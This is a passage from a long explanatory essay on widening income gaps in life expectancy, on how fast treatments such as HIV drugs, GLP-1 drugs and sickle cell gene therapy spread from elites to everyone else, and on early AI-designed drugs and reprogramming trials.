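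Groups with equal death rates can still differ in health. *Re-examining the social gradient in health* found no clear class gradient in adult mortality among Dutch men born between 1850 and 1900, but found that the sons of elite families were 2.8 centimetres taller at age 20 than the sons of unskilled workers. Height partly reflects childhood food and illness, so privilege improved health in the nineteenth century, at least in childhood, but made little difference to how long adults lived.

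Hagen, Laun and colleagues (2025), in *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*, measured the later gap across the whole country. Using records of 9.4 million people, they ranked those aged 40 and over by household income and estimated the difference in remaining life expectancy at 40 between the top and bottom 1 percent. They left out people with no income and the lowest 3 percent of earners.

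| | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.5 years | 4.2 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| Women | no data | 3.8 years | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.6 |

The gap tripled among men even though Sweden had tax-funded health care and, until the early 1990s, falling income inequality and rising social spending. But an older study, *Trends in absolute socioeconomic inequalities in mortality in Sweden and New Zealand* (2006), found that the difference in death rates between high-income and low-income Swedish men roughly halved over the 1980s and 1990s. It relied on a fairly small survey, so the national records are more trustworthy.

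Sickness can reduce income, which would exaggerate the gap. Hagen and colleagues used income from two years before each year of deaths, which removes the effect of sudden illness but not of a disease that keeps someone out of work for a decade. Lost income from long illnesses could therefore account for part of the gap at any one date. It could explain the widening only if sickness had come to reduce income much more, in a period when the welfare state was mostly becoming more generous.

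### How wide the gaps are now

The next table gives recent estimates for three countries. The Swedish row repeats Hagen and colleagues' latest figures. The German row is from *The life expectancy gap* (2025), and the English rows are from *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (2026) and *Frailty-free life expectancy and its association with socio-economic characteristics* (2025).

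| Country | Groups compared | What the gap measures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2010s | Top and bottom 1% by income | Remaining life expectancy at 40 | 10.9 years | 8.6 years |
| Germany, 2020–22 | Least and most deprived areas | Life expectancy at birth | 7.2 years | 4.3 years |
| England | Least and most deprived fifths of areas | Life expectancy at birth | 6.3 years (both sexes) | 6.3 years (both sexes) |
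| England | Wealthiest and poorest fifths | Years free of frailty after 50 | 9.8 years | 11.1 years |

These figures don't show that Sweden is less equal than Germany or England. The top and bottom 1 percent are much further apart than the top and bottom fifths, and a deprived area contains some well-off households. The German gap has widened since 2003–05, when it was 5.7 years for men and 2.6 for women, and was widest during the COVID-19 pandemic.

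Gaps in healthy life expectancy are larger than gaps in total life expectancy. In England, people in the least deprived areas can expect 70 years in good health, while those in the most deprived areas can expect 51, a difference of 18.5 years. That is almost three times the gap in total life expectancy.

A 2016 study by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, cited by Clarke and colleagues, found that the difference in life expectancy between the richest and poorest 5 percent of Americans grew by up to three years between 2001 and 2014. *The geography of American longevity* (Niazi, 2026) reports differences of more than 20 years between counties. That comparison uses life expectancy figures from 2010–2015, and the extremes among more than 3,000 counties will always be far apart, so it is weak evidence about the gap between rich and poor Americans today.

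Some measures show no widening. *Generational variation and life‑course accumulation of social inequalities in all-cause mortality* (2026) found that Germans of low social status had 2.3 times the mortality of those of high status, with no clear change in the ratio between 1996 and 2023. But the margin of error allows for anything from a modest fall in the ratio to a doubling.

*Forecasting Inequalities in Survival to Retirement Age by Socioeconomic Status* (2024) explains why comparisons by education need care. When most people left school early, the least educated group was a cross-section of society. As schooling expanded, this group became smaller and more disadvantaged, so its relative mortality could rise even if nobody's health got worse. Hagen and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking people by income, because the bottom 1 percent is always the same share of the population.

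### Smoking, drinking and diet

Smoking is the best-supported single cause of the widening, partly because the rich once smoked at least as much as everyone else. A 1951 survey classified only 13 percent of British doctors as non-smokers, a share similar to that in the general population. In Sweden, the middle and upper classes smoked more than workers until the 1940s, then were the first to quit once the dangers became widely known.

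In Swedish surveys, smoking went from being more common among the rich to being more common among the poor. In 1968, the odds of smoking among the poorest fifth of men were about 0.8 times those among the richest fifth, and the ratio for women was 0.3. By 2017, the ratios had risen to 4.6 for men and 2.9 for women.

Smoking can shorten life by up to ten years. If 40 percent of a poor group and 10 percent of a rich group smoked for life, and each smoker lost ten years, smoking would create a three-year gap in average lifespan between the groups. That would be a large part of the lifespan gaps between politicians and the public.

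Drinking followed a similar course. *The Richer the Better?* (Debiasi and Dribe, 2019) cites evidence that in the 1920s male managers and professionals were twice as likely to die of cirrhosis as skilled and semi-skilled workers. Today heavy drinking does more damage among the poor. The review *Alcohol and life expectancy* (2025) reports that smoking and alcohol together accounted for about 30 to 55 percent of the life expectancy gaps between income groups in four Nordic countries from 1995 to 2007.

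Diet and exercise probably matter too, but their effects are harder to separate. Rich diets and desk jobs once put the elite at greater risk of heart disease. Since then, manual work has become less common and fattening food has become much cheaper, while wealthier people have taken up exercise and healthier eating.

Habits still can't explain everything. The politicians' relative advantage began to grow before 1940, but scientists did not tie cigarettes to lung cancer until the early 1950s. Among Swedish women, the class gradient appeared between 1950 and 1969, when richer women were smoking more than poorer ones. Hagen and colleagues discuss more recent data from Finland, which suggest that smoking and alcohol still cause roughly 40 percent of the gap between income groups but very little of its latest growth. Progress among the poorest fifth of Finns has stalled across a wider range of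 diseases.

Money may also affect health more directly than the Swedish trends suggest. *Left behind?* (2025) compared equally deprived parts of England and found that those in the north fell further behind the rest between 2004 and 2020, with household income among the main contributors. Because the study compares areas rather than individuals, the apparent effect of income may be due to other local problems. Hagen and colleagues cite research on Swedish lottery players as evidence that extra money has little or no effect on health. But a prize won in adulthood doesn't change whether someone grew up poor, and it may improve health less in Sweden than in a country with weaker public services.

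### Faster use of heart drugs

The main medical explanation is that elites got better treatment for heart disease and strokes. In 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt's blood pressure was 230/126, which doctors would now treat as an emergency. Winston Churchill's was 160/90 in 1949. Both men died of strokes. Doctors then were still debating whether high blood pressure was harmful, so even the most powerful patients could get little help.

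Long-term studies after the war showed that high blood pressure shortens life by around five years. Diuretics, the first widely used drugs for it, arrived in 1959. Clarke and colleagues suggest that politicians may have started taking such drugs sooner than the public, but this is a hypothesis because they have no records of who took them. It also can't explain why the politicians' advantage began to grow two decades before the drugs existed.

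Swedish death records allow a rough check. The table uses results from *SES inequalities in cause-specific adult mortality* and shows the death rate of men in non-manual jobs divided by that of men in manual jobs. A ratio below 1 means that non-manual workers had the lower death rate.

| Cause of death | 1922–67 | 1968–89 | 1990–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulatory disease | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
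| Respiratory disease and lung cancer | 1.09 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Cancers of other kinds | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Infectious disease | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Accidents, violence and other external causes | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The reversal in heart disease is consistent with the arrival of blood pressure drugs and, later, statins. But non-manual workers' position improved at about the same time for every other group of causes of death, including accidents, which heart drugs can't prevent. The large change in lung disease is more likely to reflect smoking.

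Bengtsson and colleagues doubt that health care was a key factor because the gradient appeared about 20 years earlier among women, whereas better care should have helped both sexes at once. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because middle-aged men die of heart disease more often than middle-aged women, so a new heart drug could change men's death rates more. Before 1968, non-manual women's clearest advantage was in infectious disease, with a death rate about a quarter lower than that of manual workers. Unequal use of sulfa drugs probably doesn't explain this, because the drugs were very cheap in Sweden and Bengtsson and colleagues know of no evidence that class affected their use. Worse nutrition among working-class women may be one reason.

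### Stress and the selection of healthy people

The epidemiologist Michael Marmot argues that low rank itself damages health. People in junior jobs have less control over their work, and the resulting stress raises blood pressure and weakens resistance to infection. His evidence comes from the Whitehall studies of British civil servants, in which mortality rose step by step from the highest grade to the lowest, even though none of the staff were destitute.

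This theory doesn't fit the history of the gradient well. Servants and farm labourers had little control over their work in 1900, yet in Sweden they died at about the same rates as their employers. Bengtsson and colleagues cite a historian who dates modern workplace stress to the 1970s, but a change in how people talk about stress is not good evidence that there was more of it. High rank hasn't always been healthy either. Batinti and colleagues cite a study of white-collar staff at General Electric in 1930, in which senior managers and executives lived three to five years less than people below them.

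The Whitehall pattern could also arise because healthy people are more likely to win promotion. The economists Anne Case and Christina Paxson argue that this selection explains the pattern better than stress does. Politicians are an even clearer case of selection. If it matters, their survival advantage should be greatest just after election and fade with time. The rise in SMRs with longer follow-up fits this prediction, though relative gaps in death rates tend to shrink with age anyway.

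Comparing election winners with losers removes much of the selection effect, because both groups were fit enough to stand for office. In close American elections, winners lived about a year longer than losers. Among candidates for head of government in 17 countries, winners lived slightly shorter lives than runners-up. Holding office therefore seems to contribute little to a gap of four to eight years, and most of the gap must come from what politicians share with the candidates they defeat.

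Selection can explain the widening only if it became stronger, since candidates had to be healthy in 1900 too. Television may have favoured candidates who looked fit, and parliaments may have recruited more graduates, who were increasingly outliving the public anyway. But the mortality of US Supreme Court judges, who never face voters, followed the same pattern as that of politicians. It was similar to the public's until 1950 and lower afterwards.

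### How much of the widening medicine explains

Hagen and colleagues come closest to measuring how much medicine contributed. They compared deaths before age 75 among the richest and poorest quarters of Swedes at the beginning and end of their data. The decline in these deaths added 3.0 years to the lives of the richest men and 1.5 years to those of the poorest. It added 1.3 years for the richest women and 0.7 years for the poorest.

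They then sorted the causes of death with a standard international list. Preventable deaths are those that public health measures or healthier living could have averted, and treatable deaths are those that timely medical care could have averted. Some causes, including most heart disease and strokes, count as both. The table shows how much each group contributed to the extra years the rich gained. The last row is the remainder after the first two.

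| Cause of death | Share of the difference, men | Share of the difference, women |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable only | 29% | 57% |
| Both preventable and treatable | 53% | 10% |
| Treatable only, or neither | 18% | 33% |

Rich and poor gained almost equally from the fall in deaths from purely treatable causes, which is strong evidence that Swedish hospitals and doctors were not giving the rich much better care for those diseases. Most of the last row must therefore come from deaths listed as unavoidable.

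Heart drugs would have their effect in the mixed group. If unequal treatment were responsible for that group's entire contribution, medicine would explain about half of the widening among men and a tenth among women. The true shares are probably lower, because smoking and diet affect the same diseases. Women's results also count against a large role for heart drugs. The poorest women gained 0.85 years from falling circulatory deaths and the richest gained 0.71, although the ratio between their death rates still rose.

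These limits apply only to deaths before 75 in a country with universal care. Medicine could have a larger effect among the very old, whom the analysis did not cover, and in the United States, where many people have had no health insurance. The politicians' lead peaked higher in the United States than elsewhere, which fits that possibility but could have other causes.

Drugs and operations explain a minority of Sweden's widening gap, and perhaps very little of it among women. Medical knowledge contributed more than these treatments, because richer people were the first to act on research showing which habits were dangerous. Quitting smoking is free and doesn't require a doctor, yet poor Swedes were still far more likely to smoke than rich ones in 2017.

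## What determined how fast advantages spread

Penicillin went on open sale in the United States about three years after the first American patient received it, while London's poor waited almost two centuries to eat oranges regularly. Wealth can't explain all of this difference, because inoculation and vaccination also spread at very different speeds within Sweden. How fast an advantage spread must also have depended a lot on the treatment itself and on who paid for it.

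The table compares three older treatments with three newer ones. Antiretroviral drugs stop HIV from multiplying, GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and gene therapy for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, alters a patient's own blood-forming cells.

| Treatment | Cost of one more dose | Skill needed | Length of use | Patent control | Benefit to others | Who paid | Approximate lag |
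|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | Almost nothing | Moderate | Once | None | Harmful unless everyone had it together | Families, then parishes | Over 40 years from court to English villages |
| Vaccination | Almost nothing | Low | Once, then boosters | None | Large | Parishes and states | 20 years within Sweden, over a century between countries |
| Penicillin | High in 1943, pennies by 1950 | Moderate | Days | Weak | Some | US government, then patients | About 3 years within the US, decades between countries |
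| HIV drugs | Low | Moderate | Lifelong | Strong until 2001, then weaker | Large | Donors and governments | About 20 years from rich countries to half of all patients |
| GLP-1 drugs | Low | Low | Years, often lifelong | Strong in the US | Little | Insurers, governments and patients | Unfinished after 5 years |
| Sickle cell gene therapy | Very high | Very high | Once | Strong | None | Insurers and governments | Unknown, with few patients treated so far |

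These lags are only roughly comparable. The inoculation figure measures spread within one country, while the HIV drug figure mainly measures spread from rich countries to poor ones, which is usually slower.

### How HIV drugs became cheap

Doctors in rich countries began using combinations of three antiretroviral drugs in late 1996, which turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one. In *Driving a decade of change* (2011), 't Hoen, Berger and colleagues report that treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year in 2000, when only one in a thousand Africans with HIV could get it. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* reports that UN agencies, academics and major donors argued for funding prevention there instead of treatment.

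The price of HIV drugs fell because Indian law did not allow patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so Indian companies could legally copy them. In early 2001 one of these companies, Cipla, offered the three-drug combination for $350 a year. The patent holders already gave poor countries discounts, but their lowest published price for the same drugs was about $1,000.

Cipla offered the drugs for about 97 percent less than the original price, although nobody had discovered a cheaper kind of drug. Most of the original price must therefore have covered something other than manufacturing. Some of it paid for research, which Cipla did not have to fund, so the low price doesn't prove that companies would have developed the drugs without patents.

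Prices then fell more slowly. The Global Fund pools donors' money to buy treatment. Its *2025 Results Report* (2025) puts the price of a year's treatment at $75 in 2018 and as little as $35 in 2025, and compares this with about $10,000 when the fund began work in 2002. But generic drugs were already on offer for $350 a year by then, so the fund's bulk buying can explain at most the later fall from $350 to $35.

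### What activists and donors did

Activists helped make it politically possible for poor countries to buy the copies. In 1998, 41 drug companies sued South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' group, intervened in the case and organised protests, and the companies withdrew in April 2001. That year, students and researchers also pressured Yale University, which held the patent on the HIV drug stavudine. The patent prevented the use of the generic in South Africa, where the brand-name version cost 34 times as much. Yale renegotiated its licence to allow generic versions in developing countries.

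In November 2001, members of the World Trade Organization adopted the Doha Declaration, which affirmed that governments could put public health first when applying patent rules. They can do this by issuing a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make or import a patented drug in return for a payment to the patent holder. Canada granted 613 of these licences between 1969 and 1992 to lower its drug prices. Brazil, which gave free treatment to everyone with HIV who needed it, issued one for the drug efavirenz in 2007. According to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*, the licence saved the government about $30 million a year.

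't Hoen and her co-authors worked for organisations that campaigned for cheaper medicines, so they may have overstated what campaigning achieved. Cipla could have made its offer even if nobody had protested. But poor countries would have had more trouble accepting it if the companies had won in South Africa.

Even $350 a year was more than many African patients could pay, so the low price had little effect until donors provided money. The Global Fund and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, paid for much of the expansion. PEPFAR bought mainly brand-name drugs at first, but generics rose from 15 percent of its HIV drugs in 2005 to 89 percent in 2008, which saved an estimated $323 million over four years.

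UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026) reports that treatment reached 24 percent of people with HIV worldwide in 2010, 47 percent in 2015 and 78 percent in 2025. After the price had fallen by 97 percent, it took about 15 more years for half of patients to get treatment. Clinics had to find infected people, and somebody had to pay for their drugs every year. Medical caution also caused part of the delay, because guidelines at first reserved treatment for people whose immune systems were already badly damaged.

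Indian companies could combine three firms' HIV drugs in a single pill because no Indian patents stood in the way. The pill made treatment easier to follow, and poor countries got it first. Rich countries did not have a three-in-one pill combining different companies' patented drugs until 2006.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

International aid for HIV fell by 18 percent in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). The number of people on treatment still rose by 2.7 percent, to 32.1 million. It had previously grown by an average of 4 percent a year, and at that rate about 400,000 more people would have been on treatment by the end of 2025. Some slowdown was likely anyway, since fewer people remained untreated. Deaths fell from 600,000 to 570,000.

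HIV prevention suffered much more than treatment. In 62 countries with early data, the number of people taking drugs to prevent HIV infection fell 38 percent in a year. Donors had paid for about two-thirds of prevention in low- and middle-income countries, and governments used their own money to protect treatment first. Brodie's *HIV transition justice in Africa*, a review of 30 studies, also found that drug supplies often survived while testing, prevention and outreach shrank.

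Governments did not protect every patient from the cuts in US aid. One study estimated that the cuts left 77,000 fewer children on HIV treatment (Channel Africa, *US aid cuts leave 77 000 fewer children on HIV treatment*). Only 54 percent of children with HIV were on treatment in 2025. The cuts continued in 2026, when the United States decided to end funding for HIV projects in South Africa (Holt, 2026, *U.S. Aid Withdrawal for HIV 'Devastating'*). More than 54 countries have planned to spend more of their own money, but a $4.3 billion shortfall remains, according to Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026).

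It is too early to know how many infections the cuts will cause, because many people don't learn that they have HIV until years later. UNAIDS estimates that meeting its targets for 2030 would prevent 3.2 million infections. UNAIDS has an interest in stressing the danger, since its future came into question in 2026. But fewer people taking preventive drugs will almost certainly mean more infections.

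The cuts also show that access to lifelong treatment can spread widely and then shrink again. HIV drugs work only while patients keep taking them, whereas a child vaccinated against smallpox stayed protected for a decade or more even if the parish ran out of money the next year.

### An HIV injection with almost no lag

Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, reached poor countries much faster than the first antiretrovirals. The Global Fund delivered it to two African countries within four months of its US approval in 2025, according to the fund's *Procurement and Market Shaping* (2026). The drug was still under patent, but its maker, Gilead, had agreed to supply poor countries and to license generic versions. Donors had also committed money in advance.

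By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir to prevent HIV. The launch was quick, but the drug has not yet spread widely, since 1.2 million people catch HIV each year. Generic versions should cost $40 a year in eligible lower-income countries from 2027, compared with a US list price of about $28,000. UNAIDS warns that prices for middle-income countries remain unclear. These countries can be too rich to qualify for the lowest price but unable to afford the full one. They already pay more than poorer countries for the HIV drugs used when standard ones fail.

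### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs began as diabetes treatments. US regulators approved one of them, semaglutide, for weight loss in 2021. It was sold as Wegovy, at a list price of about $1,350 a month. People usually regain much of the weight after stopping, so many will need the drugs for years.

Very little of this price pays for manufacturing. Barber and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines* that companies could sell a month's supply of semaglutide at a profit for less than $5. Semaglutide's main US patents last until about 2032, and those on its rival tirzepatide (Zepbound) until about 2036. Semaglutide lost its protection in India, China, Brazil and Canada in 2026, so cheap copies may become common in several poorer countries years before Americans can legally buy them.

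US prices of GLP-1 drugs have already fallen without generic competition. In early 2026, people paying cash could buy the lowest dose of a pill for about $150 a month and the strongest injections for about $450. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans over 65, pays $245 a month under a deal that ends in December 2027, according to Gounder (2026), in *Do GLP-1 drugs pay for themselves?*. In July 2026 it began covering the drugs for weight loss alone, at $50 a month for eligible patients, according to CBS News' *Medicare to cover GLP-1 drugs for weight loss for the first time*.

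Medicare's $50 price for GLP-1 drugs excludes some of the people who might benefit most. *The Medicare GLP-1 Discount Has One Big Catch* (Fortiér, 2026) reports that some patients don't qualify because they have another illness that the drugs can treat. Their ordinary Medicare plans are supposed to decide whether to cover the drugs for that illness, but *Medicare Plans Rarely Cover Anti-Obesity Drugs for Other FDA-Approved Purposes* (Millman, 2026) reports that few cover them.

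Younger Americans depend mainly on employers or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Gounder reports that employers are dropping weight-loss coverage for 2027. At the start of 2026, only about a quarter of state Medicaid programmes covered the drugs for obesity. Without insurance, a price of $245 a month would take almost 10 percent of a $30,000 income but 1.5 percent of a $200,000 income. Among people who pay for the drugs themselves, use will therefore probably rise with income, even where poorer people are more likely to be obese. Insurance rules also create gaps between people with the same income but different ages, employers or diagnoses.

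### Why few patients have had sickle cell gene therapy

In sickle cell disease, red blood cells become stiff and curved and block small blood vessels, which causes severe pain and gradually damages organs. In December 2023, US regulators approved two gene therapies for it. Casgevy, made by Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, edits a patient's blood-forming cells so they again produce the type of haemoglobin babies have before birth. Lyfgenia adds a working gene instead. In Casgevy's main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

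By the autumn of 2025, only a few dozen patients worldwide had received Casgevy outside trials. The US list prices, $2.2 million for Casgevy and $3.1 million for Lyfgenia, are an obstacle, but the procedure itself is also slow.

Doctors first filter blood-forming cells from the patient's blood, often over several hospital visits because one collection doesn't yield enough. Editing and testing the cells in a factory then takes months. Before getting the cells back, the patient needs strong chemotherapy, which can cause infertility, to clear out the old bone marrow. The patient then spends about five weeks in hospital while the new cells start making blood. Some people who could get the treatment understandably decide against it.

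Hospital capacity also limits how many patients can be treated. If each patient occupies a specialised bed for five weeks, one bed can serve about ten patients a year. Vertex estimates that about 16,000 Americans have severe enough disease to qualify, so treating them all within a year would take more than 1,500 such beds. Penicillin became cheap because one large tank could supply thousands of patients. Manufacturers may learn to make edited cells more cheaply, but they can't spread the cost of a batch over many patients because each batch is for one person.

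Governments have agreed to pay for some patients' treatment. In 2025, England's National Health Service agreed to treat about 50 sickle cell patients a year. The US government negotiated a Medicaid deal that ties payment to results, and 33 states joined. Medicaid insures about half of Americans with sickle cell disease, most of whom are Black. The early patients are therefore not an economic elite, and the slow start is mainly due to a shortage that affects rich and poor patients alike.

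The gap between countries could last much longer. About three-quarters of babies with sickle cell disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals can perform gene therapy. Many African children with the disease don't even get daily penicillin, which protects them against deadly infections, or hydroxyurea, an inexpensive drug that reduces pain crises. Even a large cut in the price of gene therapy would do little for them until they had reliable basic care. A version that doctors could inject, without removing cells or using chemotherapy, would change this, but none is yet in routine use.

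### Whether elites shared medicine because they needed workers and soldiers

Harari argues that elites paid for mass medicine because they needed healthy workers and soldiers. If he is right, workers and soldiers should have received care first, and spending should have risen as conscription and factory work expanded. People who neither worked nor fought should have received care later, and less of it.

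Some of the history fits Harari's account. English parishes often paid for inoculation to save on poor relief, and the London parish of St Martin in the Fields, which stood to save little, seems to have paid for none in the eighteenth century. But mass inoculation was also more dangerous in a large city, so the difference may have had little to do with money. Saving on poor relief is also a narrower motive than the one Harari describes.

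Military medicine is better evidence. Sweden's army began revaccinating recruits in 1849, and the US army took 85 percent of American penicillin in 1944. In Britain, the army rejected many volunteers for the Boer War of 1899–1902 as physically unfit, and the alarm helped persuade Parliament to provide school meals in 1906 and medical inspections of schoolchildren in 1907. Britain's National Insurance Act of 1911 gave many workers access to a doctor but left out their wives and children, which is close to what Harari's argument predicts.

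Later policy fits much less well. The United States still had military conscription when it created Medicare in 1965, but it guaranteed insurance to people over 65 and has never guaranteed it to all working-age adults. Recent decisions on GLP-1 drugs follow the same pattern, with Medicare adding coverage for weight loss as employers remove it. An employer may pay for years of treatment and lose the worker before the savings arrive, even though employers seem to have the most direct interest in healthy workers.

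Medicine also kept spreading after conscription ended. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and public spending on health has since more than doubled as a share of national income in both countries. Ageing populations and new treatments explain much of this growth, but a state that valued people mainly as soldiers would have had little reason to pay for it.

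Foreign aid for HIV is even harder to explain by a need for workers or soldiers. UNAIDS reports that 29 million of the 32.1 million people on treatment live in developing countries. Donors paid for many of them, although very few would ever work in a donor country's factories or serve in its army. Donors did have some selfish reasons, such as gaining diplomatic influence and limiting an epidemic that crosses borders, but these differ from a need for labour.

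Treatment also has to cost less than the worker's output is worth. If a worker adds $2,000 a year to the economy, a government interested only in output would refuse a $10,000 treatment but pay for a $35 one. High costs may be one reason several African countries with severe epidemics were slow to adopt treatment plans, despite losing many workers. At $35, even a weak motive, such as compassion, is enough.

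The claim therefore describes some early programmes well but fails as a general explanation, because it can't explain new programmes for retired people or foreigners. A defender could still argue that states built the older systems when they needed workers and soldiers and then kept them out of habit, which may be partly true of Britain's health service.

### Voting rights as a rival cause

Retired people vote in large numbers, which is a simpler explanation for Medicare than any need for their labour. Voting rights are also a plausible cause of earlier public health programmes. Many countries extended the vote in the same decades as they built up mass armies and industry, so national trends alone can't separate the effect of voting rights from that of the need for soldiers and workers. Britain, for example, introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to almost all men in 1918.

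American women's suffrage offers a better test, because women gained the vote at different times in different states and the army did not conscript them. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) found that local spending on public health rose soon after women could vote and that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent. States that chose to let women vote may have been changing in other ways too, but this is less of a problem because the 1920 constitutional amendment forced suffrage on states that had refused it.

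*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) studies a change that isolates the effect of political power even better. Brazilian voters used to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and officials rejected many ballots from people who could barely read. In 1998, municipalities above a population cutoff switched to electronic machines that displayed candidates' photographs, while those just below it kept paper. The machines effectively gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate, mostly poor people. Public spending on health care then rose, and less educated mothers had more prenatal visits and fewer underweight babies. The machines didn't make anyone more useful as a worker or soldier, so these gains must have come from political power.

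The segregated American South also suggests that needing people as workers and soldiers was not enough to spread health advantages to them. Southern employers depended on Black workers and the army drafted Black men, but hospitals often turned Black Southerners away or put them in worse wards. Most also could not vote until 1965. Racism contributed to both the poor care and the denial of the vote, so this case can't show how much voting alone would have helped.

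Medicine can spread without voting rights. Sweden vaccinated most of its children when few Swedes could vote, and Harari's examples of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also support this. People with HIV in Africa had no vote in the countries that funded their treatment. But those countries could cut the aid without answering to the patients, whereas the patients' own governments moved quickly to protect drug supplies. Votes may therefore matter more for keeping access than for first getting it.

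### Which factors the cases can separate

Six treatments are too few to separate the effects of six factors, and there is no sensible way to rank the factors by importance. Comparisons in which only one or two things changed are more informative.

The clearest comparison is between HIV drugs before and after 2001. The drugs and the patients' needs stayed much the same, but generic competition cut the price by 97 percent. This shows that patents can keep a treatment expensive long after it has become cheap to make. Large-scale donor funding began soon afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show how much patents delayed treatment. The 2025 funding cuts help isolate the effect of funding. Use of preventive drugs fell sharply that year as money and services disappeared, with no comparable rise in drug prices.

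Lenacapavir shows that a patented drug can reach poor countries within months if its owner agrees to sell it cheaply there and donors will buy it. The terms of the licence matter more than whether a patent exists. Semaglutide will be another useful test, because it now has generic competition in India but not in the United States.

Inoculation could start an outbreak, so it suited villages, which could treat everyone at once, but not London. Vaccination didn't carry this risk, and it spread much faster in Sweden than inoculation had. But church assistants could also perform vaccinations, so the Swedish comparison can't show how much of the faster spread came from safety and how much from using less specialised staff.

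Low production costs and simple delivery nearly always occur together in these cases. Once factories could make penicillin and HIV drugs in bulk, ordinary clinics could also give them to patients. Sickle cell gene therapy is very expensive to produce and very hard to deliver, and its price, its patents and the shortage of hospital beds could each delay it. Still, it shows that a one-time treatment does not necessarily spread fast.

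In the table, every treatment that has reached most of the people who need it, at least in some countries, fights infectious disease, and governments or donors paid for much of the spread. This makes it hard to predict the lag for a treatment that helps only the person who takes it. Blood pressure drugs and statins are a partial guide, because they protect only the people who take them and still became common in rich countries, and very cheap once their patents expired.

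## How AI could change who gets longevity treatments, and when

No treatment has yet extended the maximum human lifespan. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record for the longest life. No drug has been proven to slow human ageing as a whole, so any prediction about who will get such treatments is about products that don't exist yet, though a few possible forerunners are in human trials.

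AI could widen the gap between elites and commoners by speeding up discovery. The eventual gap is *g* × *L*, where *g* is the elite's yearly gain in life expectancy and *L* is the commoners' lag, and faster discovery would raise *g*. AI could also make drug design, diagnosis and medical advice cheaper, which might narrow the gap by shortening *L*.

### Drugs designed with AI

US regulators had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. In two large trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether it counts as an AI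 drug is debatable. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics simulations, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib is a clearer case. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the protein to a candidate drug took about 18 months.

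Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested the drug on 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. By the end, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could forcefully breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Sixteen patients stopped early, often because of liver problems or diarrhoea. A larger trial of about 320 patients began in September 2026, with main results due in October 2029.

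Insilico has also looked for effects on ageing. The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* (2026) describes an analysis of blood from 42 of the patients using six "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's age from biological markers. After four weeks on the once-daily dose, patients looked 2.7 to 3.5 years younger on four of the clocks. But all six clocks rely partly on a protein linked to fibrosis, so the result may reflect a change in the lung disease. The statistical evidence was also weaker by week 12.

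The wider record of AI-discovered drugs is mixed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that they have done better than other drugs in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, but that this advantage may not last. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, a 2024 analysis found that about 40 percent of AI drugs succeeded, similar to the historical average. Primack and Rychlewski (September 2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, concluded that the industry's claims went beyond its results.

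These results are weak evidence of what current AI can do, because drugs take so long to test. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and the first trial of rentosertib in patients began in 2023. AI has improved a lot since then, but drugs designed with today's models will not have late-stage results for several years.

### The first test of cellular reprogramming

In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Fully reprogramming cells inside a living body would be dangerous, because they could form tumours. Researchers hope that partial reprogramming, which uses some of the genes for a limited time, can make a cell younger without changing its type.

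Life Biosciences, a Boston company, is testing this on glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Its gene therapy, ER-100, leaves out the gene most closely linked to cancer and delivers the other three by injection into the eye. Patients then take a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to activate the genes.

Doctors had treated the first patient in the ER-100 trial by June 2026 (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). In October, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reported that three people had received ER-100, that it appeared safe, and that two of them had early signs of better vision. The next group will get three times the dose, according to the Chinese news report *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (凤凰网, 2026).

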